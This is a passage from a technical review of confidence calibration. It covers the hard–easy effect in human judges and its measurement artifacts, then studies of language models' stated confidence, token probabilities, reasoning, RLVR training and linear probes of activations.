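Suppose a person answers 300 questions and privately judges, with perfect accuracy, the chance that each answer is right. The chance is 60% for 100 of the questions, 75% for another 100 and 90% for the rest. In each group, the person reports the privately judged number for half of the questions and splits the other half evenly between the other two numbers.

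| | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence, by real chance of being right | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Share of right answers, by stated confidence | 71% | 75% | 79% |

Answers given with 90% confidence are right only 79% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. Grouping questions by difficulty instead shows a hard–easy effect. The easiest questions, which have a 90% chance of a right answer, get a mean confidence of only 79%, which looks like underconfidence, while the hardest, which have a 60% chance, get 71%. The limits of the scale also contribute to this effect, because confidence can only be too high at 60% and too low at 90%.

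Juslin and colleagues accept that some regression is more than a measurement problem. If people's confidence is really too high on one subject and too low on another, new questions will show the same pattern. But Juslin and colleagues doubt that a thinking bias is the cause. If people were overconfident because they searched their memory for supporting evidence, they would have to start searching for opposing evidence once a set of questions became easy enough to make them underconfident.

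### What remains after correction

Juslin and colleagues corrected the 17 representative data sets from their own laboratory for the limits of the scale and for linear dependency. The table shows how the overconfidence score changed with accuracy.

| | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Corrected for the limits of the scale | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
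| Corrected for both | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

A slope of −0.63 means that when accuracy rises by ten points, overconfidence falls by 6.3 points, so confidence rises by only 3.7. After both corrections, confidence rises by eight points.

To correct for the limits of the scale, the researchers fitted almost 40,000 answers with a model in which people's private confidence is well calibrated but they add random error when they report it. In the best fit, the errors had a standard deviation of about 14 points, which would produce a slope of −0.22 without any bias. To correct for linear dependency, they used a method from Klayman and colleagues. They split the questions in each data set into two parts and measured accuracy on one and overconfidence on the other, so that luck in one part could not affect both measurements. When Klayman and colleagues applied this method to questions on eight topics, they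 no longer found a significant hard–easy effect.

The interval for the corrected slope runs from −0.47 to 0.07, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one. The correction for the scale may also remove some real bias, because it treats any miscalibration that looks like random error as random error. Edgar Merkle and others later concluded that the estimated error probably includes systematic biases. Juslin and colleagues themselves warn that mistakes in the two corrections could add up.

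### Why almost every judge shows the effect

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that the effect appears under very general conditions. Let $d$ be accuracy on a test and $f$ mean confidence. The covariance between accuracy and overconfidence across tests is

$$\text{cov}(d, f-d) = \text{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\text{corr}(d,f)\,\text{sd}(f) - \text{sd}(d)\bigr]$$

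Overconfidence therefore falls as accuracy rises exactly when

$$\text{corr}(d,f)\,\text{sd}(f) < \text{sd}(d)$$

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the effect must appear if confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. This is usually true of two-option questions, where each answer scores 0 or 1 but confidence ranges only from 0.5 to 1.

A judge who picks confidence numbers without reading the questions shows the hard–easy effect, because those numbers are uncorrelated with accuracy. A judge who gives the exact chance of being right on every question also shows it, because lucky answers make a test look easier and lower the measured overconfidence, while unlucky answers do the opposite.

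For judges in between, Merkle used the same kind of error model as Juslin and colleagues. If $t$ is the real chance that an answer is right and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in reported confidence, the effect appears whenever

$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1-t)]$$

If the chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the right-hand side is 0.167. Estimates of people's error variance range from 0.015 to 0.03. Other realistic spreads gave the same result, and the effect disappeared only when judges were nearly certain about every question. Merkle concludes that the effect can't be used to tell how good a judge is, and that predicting it is not evidence for a theory of confidence.

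The proof is about the direction of the slope, however, and researchers can still learn something from its size. Merkle's calculations with the error model assume that all tests draw on the same pool of questions, so they differ in difficulty only by chance. If tests really differ in difficulty, a perfectly calibrated judge's confidence will follow those differences, and only luck will create a slope:

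$$\text{slope} = -\frac{\text{variance due to luck}}{\text{variance due to real difficulty} + \text{variance due to luck}}$$

Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 questions per test, luck adds variation with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the slope is −0.27. With 1,000 questions per test, that standard deviation falls to 1.4 points, and the slope is −0.02. Language models can easily answer thousands of questions, so luck should create little of the effect in large tests of them, and a steep slope there needs another explanation.

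### Rational judges and real biases

Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, argues that perfectly rational people would show the hard–easy effect. Being wrong more often than you expected doesn't make you irrational. If a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, you should be 60% confident of heads on each of 100 tosses, even if only 30 turn out to be heads. Dorst therefore wants researchers to compare people with how a rational judge would do on the same test, rather than with perfect calibration.

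Dorst simulated a rational judge who recognises coins with biases between 50% and 100% and states each coin's bias as her confidence that it will land heads. She was perfectly calibrated across all tests, but her mean confidence was 72.7% on tests where 60% of the coins landed heads and 77% on tests where 90% did. She could tell when a test had unusually many weakly biased coins, but she couldn't foresee bad luck.

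In this simulation, only about 0.06% of tests had a success rate as low as 60%, whereas real quizzes are often that hard. Dorst therefore simulated subjects on which the evidence is more misleading than usual, though the judge can't detect this. In that version, 17.5% of the tests had a success rate below 60%. In another version, a test-maker accepted or rejected questions to reach a chosen difficulty. Both versions produced a clear hard–easy effect, and adding some random error to the judge's confidence gave results similar to those of real people.

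The simulations show that the hard–easy effect is compatible with rationality, but they are weaker evidence that people are rational. Dorst chose how much the misleadingness varied between subjects instead of measuring it, and a biased judge could produce similar results. Whether the judge is rational also matters less to someone relying on a language model. If the model states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, it misleads the user whether it handled its evidence badly or learned from misleading text.

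Griffin and Tversky do propose a real bias, in which people favor evidence that looks strong but isn't reliable. Juslin and colleagues object that the randomly drawn questions about US states in that study were hard enough to produce apparent overconfidence for statistical reasons alone. They say one could similarly demonstrate a bias towards underconfidence by using only very easy questions.

Juslin and colleagues would find overconfidence more convincing on question sets where people get more than 75% right, because the artifacts predict underconfidence there. They found no study with randomly drawn questions that showed it to a significant degree. This is good evidence against a general tendency towards overconfidence on such questions. But this test would miss a bias that affects only hard questions. Griffin and Tversky's bias might be of this kind if questions are easy because the evidence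 is reliable. A more direct test would vary the strength and the reliability of the evidence separately and measure how confidence changes with each.

### Eleven language models on six question sets

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the hard–easy effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. They classed DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 as reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. They classed DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 as chat models.

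The table averages the published results for the 11 models. The models stated a mean confidence of 88% and got 79% of the questions right. Weighting each model's results by the number of questions gives lower figures, 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point gap.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Judge supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |
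| LifeEval | Predict a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| LSAT-AR | Solve logic problems from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
| BoolQ | Answer true-or-false questions | 82% | 92% |
| SAT-EN | Answer questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 96% | 91% |

On average, the models were overconfident on the four harder sets and underconfident on the two easier ones, SAT-EN and SciQ. The size and direction of the nine-point gap therefore depend on the mix of questions.

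The sets differed in more than difficulty. The models did better on SAT-EN than on BoolQ, but their mean confidence was ten points lower on SAT-EN. The prompts may partly explain this, because the models gave only their confidence in the answer they chose for BoolQ, but for SAT-EN they gave probabilities for all four options that had to add up to 100%. Any probability they gave to the other options therefore lowered their confidence in the chosen one.

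HaluEval is even less comparable because the researchers decided how many of the supplied answers were correct, so its accuracy doesn't measure the models' ability. The prompt also presented each answer as the model's own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found tends to raise confidence.

### Varying only the difficulty

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. In a typical question, the model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25 and must guess the age at which he will die. It also states how confident it is that its guess is within a given number of years of the truth. The permitted error is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the person's sex and minimum age vary between questions.

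No individual's death decides whether the answer is right. The researchers calculate the chance of success from US Social Security life tables. If the model guesses age $k$ with a permitted error of $r$ years, the chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that a person of that sex and minimum age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the chance of success for the best possible guess.

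When the guess had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance of success was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. The chance of success rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by 46.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
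| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and real chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The slopes are positive here because they relate overconfidence to difficulty instead of accuracy. A calibrated model would have a slope of 0, and a model that always stated the same confidence would have a slope of about 1. When the chance of success fell by ten points, the reasoning models lowered their confidence by roughly eight points and the chat models by roughly three. The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, so both groups guessed ages well.

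### Which artifacts LifeEval removes

LifeEval removes linear dependency. Life tables give the exact chance that a guess is right, so luck doesn't affect the score, and the difficulty of each question doesn't depend on the model's answer. Accuracy also has no sampling error that could cause regression to the mean. A perfectly calibrated model therefore shows no hard–easy effect on LifeEval, unlike the perfect judge in Merkle's proof.

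The limits of the confidence scale remain a possible statistical explanation. When the real chance of being correct is close to 10%, random errors in confidence have more room to go up than down. However, the errors would have to be very large to raise mean confidence from 9.6% to 34.2%, and large random errors would fit poorly with the reasoning models' correlation of 0.94.

The rest of the effect is mostly a real failure to adjust confidence to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and a mean confidence of 80%, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Misleading evidence about human lifespans, of the kind Dorst's defence would allow, can't justify this, because anyone who is 80% sure of being right to within one year should be almost certain of being right to within 20.

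The contrast between chat and reasoning models is less clear in individual models than in the group averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model, but it solved 97% of the LSAT-AR problems, as many as the best reasoning models, and had a slope of only 0.19. The other five chat models had an average slope of 0.84. The two Claude Sonnet models counted as reasoning models but solved only 42% and 45% of the LSAT-AR problems, so they may have answered without reasoning at length. Their LifeEval slopes were still low, at 0.18 and 0.33.

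Some models may also have known the life tables from their training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for evidence of this. It found strong evidence in 22% of responses, including about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. When they kept only responses with no such evidence, the average slopes were almost the same, 0.20 and 0.73. But this left 35 to 45 responses from each of those three models, and o3's slope more than doubled to 0.41. The two Claude Sonnet models are better evidence that a model can have a low slope without knowing the tables, because only three of their 1,502 responses showed strong evidence of that knowledge.

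LifeEval also tests a different kind of uncertainty than trivia questions do. Nobody can know when a stranger will die, but a model can work out its chance of success from general facts about lifespans. With a trivia question, the uncertainty is about whether the model knows the answer. A model could therefore do well on LifeEval and still be unable to tell which facts it has learned wrongly.

### The effect on ordinary exam questions

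Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that models' confidence was similarly unresponsive to difficulty on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert-level questions came from GPQA, whose writers had or were pursuing doctorates. The table compares an easy subject with a hard one when the models gave an answer and a confidence together. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it is probably close to that limit on the hard questions.

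| | High-school biology: accuracy | High-school biology: maximum mean confidence | Expert chemistry: accuracy | Expert chemistry: maximum mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 92% | 31% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90% | 92% | 32% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Accuracy fell by about 60 points, while confidence probably fell by only 10 to 15. Luck can't explain a difference this large, since it typically moves accuracy by only about five points on a set of 100 questions. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference, because the hardest ones came from a different benchmark.

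Xu and colleagues also report that the models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did in an earlier study. But they couldn't obtain that study's questions, so the people and the models took different tests.

They then asked the models to estimate, without answering, how many of ten questions they could answer correctly. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.14 for Llama, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude and from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. These averages come from the results for each subject, because the paper's summary column appears to swap Claude's and GPT-4o's figures.

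For GPT-4o, the new prompt made confidence follow accuracy more closely. For Llama and Claude, much of the improvement came from lower confidence overall, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On college biology, ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama and from 0.042 to 0.171 for Claude. A test made mostly of hard questions would have hidden these increases.

### What rising accuracy does to training comparisons

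Training usually raises a model's accuracy. If its confidence rises by less, the model should become less overconfident, even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

In the six model pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, average accuracy rose by about five points after instruction tuning. If the uncorrected human slope of −0.63 applied, that gain should have reduced overconfidence by about three points. If confidence had not responded to accuracy at all, overconfidence would have fallen by about five.

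The average ECE of token probabilities instead rose by about 0.16. Underconfidence can raise ECE too, but if confidence had stayed the same while accuracy rose five points, ECE would probably have risen by only about 0.05. The earlier tests of Llama assistants also found that their token probabilities were too high. The hard–easy effect therefore does not plausibly explain the increase.

It can't explain the rise in the ECE of the models' stated percentages either, because the models rated all four options, and a quarter of those are correct however accurate the model is. The problem doesn't affect the GPT-4 results, because GPT-4's accuracy barely changed.

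The hard–easy effect matters more when calibration seems to improve. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, Llama3-8B's ECE on school mathematics with written reasoning fell after PPO as its accuracy rose sharply. This drop would be expected from the hard–easy effect if a model states nearly the same high confidence on every question. In an overconfident model, rising accuracy can offset an increase in confidence, so the overconfidence score or ECE alone will tend to understate how much training raised confidence.

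Researchers could allow for the hard–easy effect by measuring how the base model's confidence changes across easier and harder sets of questions. Suppose the base model states 80% confidence on a test where it gets 65% right, and its confidence usually rises by three points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. After training, the model gets 75% right on the same test. The base model's pattern predicts 83% confidence at that accuracy. If the trained model states 90%, it is seven points more confident than predicted, even though its overconfidence score is 15 points, the same as before training.

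Comparing an assistant with its own base model would show whether training changes how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. The comparison would need one set of questions for measuring accuracy and another for measuring overconfidence, or enough questions that luck has little effect. Neither LifeEval nor the study by Xu and colleagues made this comparison, so their results leave this open.

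## How well do current reasoning models state their confidence?

On one difficult test, the best reasoning models of early 2026 rated their confidence about as well as a human volunteer did, but others were badly overconfident. Such results don't show what preference training did, because most current assistants were also trained with RLVR, and developers of closed models don't release intermediate checkpoints. Experiments on open models, which separate the causes better, suggest that rewarding correct answers makes token probabilities more extreme, while reasoning before answering often makes stated confidence more accurate.

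### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions ask where objects end up after being moved, and a quarter need a precise calculation. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter. The rest have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day.

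Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer was correct. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

The table includes the best models and all five that did worse than the benchmark's baseline, a Brier score of 0.1875. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would get this score on average. The last column gives the score a model would get if it always stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence.

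| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
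| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The random-guess baseline is a poor threshold for models that are right more than half the time. A model with 69% accuracy that always stated 69% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score of about 0.21 would be worse than the baseline. The last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better than a constant rating, those of Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, and only those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's ratings were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

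Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score, though the two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places. ffrench-Constant and colleagues present this result as evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, but the differences in ECE among the top models are about as large as the variation between runs. The models differ more clearly in the last column, where Opus's ratings improved on a constant rating by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. Opus's ratings were therefore more informative about which answers were right, and Gemini matched Opus's Brier score by answering more questions correctly.

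Not every model was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. On unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence even though their guesses were right more often than that.

Brier scores improved with each release of Claude Opus and Sonnet, falling from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 across Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, and from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 across Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6. These figures don't identify which change in training was responsible. Refusals complicate comparisons between developers. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 19% of the time, and the researchers scored each of these replies as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction.

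Developers have since released stronger models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but that doesn't show better calibration. A model can make fewer false claims because it knows more or declines more questions, and still state 95% confidence in its remaining mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the developers' reports on Sonnet 4.6 or its main competitors.

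### What a reward for correct answers teaches

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model chooses A with probability $q$, its expected reward under RLVR is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. Log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, is lowest when $q = 0.6$. A base model that has learned these frequencies will therefore give A a probability of 60% and, when it samples its answers, be right 52% of the time. RLVR pushes the probability of A towards 100%, which raises accuracy to 60% but leaves the token probability 40 points too high.

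The reward does not depend on stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this objective therefore gives a model no incentive to state lower confidence in a wrong answer.

GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, has a further blind spot. It samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $m$, scaled by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

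$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

The model becomes more likely to repeat answers with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, so none of the answers becomes less likely. Training on a question therefore doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, though training on other questions might.

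Even so, rewarding correctness could indirectly make a model's stated confidence more accurate. If a model learns to check its work because checking raises its score, the checks also produce evidence about whether its answer is right.

### One model before and after RLVR

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. They used the model's "non-thinking" mode, in which it answers without long reasoning. Qwen3-8B was already a finished assistant, so the experiment shows the effect of further RLVR. The table averages results over five sets of mathematics problems.

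| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49% → 60% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 46% → 57% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes calibration worse, but calibration error (ECE) fell for both signals. For stated confidence, the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is an upper bound on mean confidence, rose from 90% to 95%. The model therefore probably became more confident, but its accuracy rose by more.

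The researchers' evidence for worse calibration is a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. After training, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Under its published definition, this measure can't exceed expected calibration error (ECE), but the value for token probabilities after training does, so the researchers may have calculated it differently. They also report that average token confidence on a 2024 competition exam rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Those averages are too high to be consistent with the accuracy and ECE they report for the same exam.

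The evidence is stronger that stated confidence became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC fell on all five question sets, to an average barely above chance. But on three sets of programming problems, average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.77 after the same kind of training. The confidence measure used for the programming problems isn't specified, so the difference could come from the task or from using token probabilities instead of stated confidence.

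Explicitly rewarding calibration doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed bunched around a few values throughout such training.

### Confidence at different points in a solution

A reasoning model's token probabilities can predict correctness poorly at the start of a solution but well by the end. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of mathematics problems. The first learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate correct solutions from a larger reasoning model. The second learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied target probabilities for each next token.

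They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. For the $k$ most likely tokens, the score is

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v} \ln p(v)$$

$c$ is large when one token has nearly all the probability. The score isn't a probability of being right, so the experiment tests discrimination, not calibration.

The researchers tested whether $c$, measured before the model began reasoning, was higher for problems that the model would go on to solve. They also averaged $c$ over each complete solution and chose the answer by a vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions. The results are averages over four sets of problems.

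| | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy when all solutions vote | Accuracy when the most confident tenth vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.32 means that the GRPO model tended to be more confident before problems it failed than before those it solved. Its scores would mislead someone who took them at face value, but they still carried information. Reversing their ranking would give an AUROC of 0.68, better than any of the other models. By the end of a solution, the same model's confidence was the most useful of the four.

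Changes in confidence over the course of a solution explain part of this. In the GRPO model, confidence was nearly the same at the start of right and wrong solutions and diverged once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, confidence became higher in wrong solutions than in right ones in the later part. When Li and colleagues measured the distilled model's confidence using only the first 60% of each solution, the accuracy of a vote among the most confident tenth rose from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below that of a vote among all the solutions.

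The two tests also differ in that one compares confidence across problems, while the other compares it across several solutions to the same problem. A fall in accuracy in the voting test doesn't prove that confidence ranked the solutions worse than chance, because voting also helps less when there are fewer solutions. The averages give two 30-problem exams as much weight as a set of 500 problems, so small differences between the models mean little.

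### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

The best evidence that reasoning models' stated confidence tracks correctness comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters to instruction-trained counterparts that don't reason at length. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration and discrimination measure. That count is uncertain because the published results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places throughout, which suggests a copying error.

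The factual questions are the most informative because long reasoning barely helped the models answer them. On NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous questions that people typed into a search engine, these three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts but better calibrated.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
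| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these improvements. Judging by the sum of accuracy and ECE, mean confidence fell by roughly 7 to 13 points. This agrees with LifeEval, where reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty more than chat models did.

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than the 0.150 it had with no reasoning. Removing hedges such as "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84, because the model then mostly used two confidence levels that separated right answers from wrong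 ones well. Removing a final passage where it assessed its own confidence made little difference.

Editing leaves the model with a one-sided argument that it wouldn't normally write, so these results may exaggerate the importance of backtracking. In a simpler test that supports the same conclusion, Yoon and colleagues showed the non-reasoning models three examples of long reasoning and asked them to reason in the same way. Without further training, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the text a model writes before it rates itself, though training may be why it writes such text by default.

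This helps reconcile the study with Ma and colleagues' results. Their model went through RLVR but still answered without long reasoning, so it gained little of the evidence that exploring alternatives can provide. Their stated-confidence results also came only from mathematics, where two of the three exceptions in the larger study occurred. Model size may matter too. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration more in larger models, and their main models were four times as large as Qwen3-8B.

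### When more reasoning entrenches a mistake

Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning improves calibration further. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025. On five question sets, the models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across the sets was about −1, as expected if the model's confidence barely changed with difficulty. The correlation was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.69.

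They then varied how much OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points, so confidence probably rose about half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, whose factual questions depend more on recall than on reasoning, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more.

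Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence. Mean confidence on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort, so longer reasoning made the models surer of their persistent mistakes. Their confidence would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well if it rose by the same amount on the questions they always got right.

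Later results also suggest diminishing returns from additional reasoning. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. All three settings use the same model, so training can't explain the differences. Yoon and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from adding "Wait" to the end of models' reasoning to make them continue.

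The purpose of the extra reasoning may matter more than its length. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before rating the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A more neutral request that didn't mention flaws slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE).

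### Smaller reasoning models and the base model as a reference

Small open models don't match the good results of the best closed models. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tried ten prompts for stated confidence and used the best. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.135 on mathematics and 0.401 on factual and science questions.

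Average accuracy was about 84% on the mathematics and 50% on the other questions. Mean confidence was at most 98% on the mathematics and 90% on the other questions, and probably close to those limits. Confidence therefore seems to have been only about eight points lower on the other questions, while accuracy was 34 points lower. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.84 for the share of 100 further answers that agreed with the first, so agreement between answers was a much better guide to which were right.

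Some methods for correcting an assistant's confidence use its base model as a reference, because base models are often better calibrated. Zollo and colleagues tested this idea on five Qwen3 reasoning models. They recorded the probability that the matching base model assigned to each reasoning model's final answer without the reasoning, and to its whole response.

| | AUROC, range over the five models |
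|---|---|
| Base model's probability for the answer alone | 0.46–0.51 |
| Base model's probability for the whole response | 0.34–0.43 |
| Agreement among the reasoning model's own answers | 0.81–0.85 |

The base models' probabilities for the answers were no better than chance at predicting correctness, and their probabilities for whole responses were worse than chance. A base model given only a mathematics question and its final answer may assign the right number a low probability because it can't solve the problem in one step. When the model is given the full reasoning, its probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. Easy, repetitive passages and unusual phrasing can change that probability a lot without affecting whether the answer is right.

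The experiment doesn't show that base models are badly calibrated on their own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found them well calibrated when they answered directly, though underconfident when they reasoned first. A base model can still be the baseline for measuring how training changes its confidence. But its probabilities are a poor guide to how confident a reasoning model should be, particularly on problems that only the reasoning model can solve. The checkpoint just before RLVR is a better baseline for measuring RLVR's effect.

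## Do models lack a sense of their own errors or report it badly?

Models usually contain more information about their errors than their stated confidence conveys, and a little training can make that confidence reflect some of it. But the information is incomplete. Even after training aimed at their confidence, models still state high confidence in some wrong answers, and part of what they learn may only be how often they get certain kinds of question right.

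If a model had no information about its errors, its internal activity would not predict them. Training could still lower its stated confidence, which would reduce ECE, but AUROC would stay near 0.5. If the model had the information but reported it badly, its internal activity would predict errors better than its stated confidence does, and brief training would raise AUROC, even on subjects absent from the training. Altering the internal activity could change the stated confidence in either case, but it could target the answers whose confidence needed changing only if the model had information about its errors.

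### Reading a model's activations

At every token, each layer of a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something else:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and the researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using answers they have already graded. They then test the probe on new questions. The model itself does not change.

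Probes often track correctness much better than stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compares the two on 1,000 trivia questions answered by Gemma 3 4B. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while six probes at different layers and tokens had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a probe to predict how often the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would solve a problem in 50 attempts. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and explained up to 55% of the variation in success on new questions. When the model had to rate its chances without solving the problem, another probe explained up to 85% of the variation in its ratings.

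To compare the two probes, Miao and Ungar calculated the cosine of the angle between their weights:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert\, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

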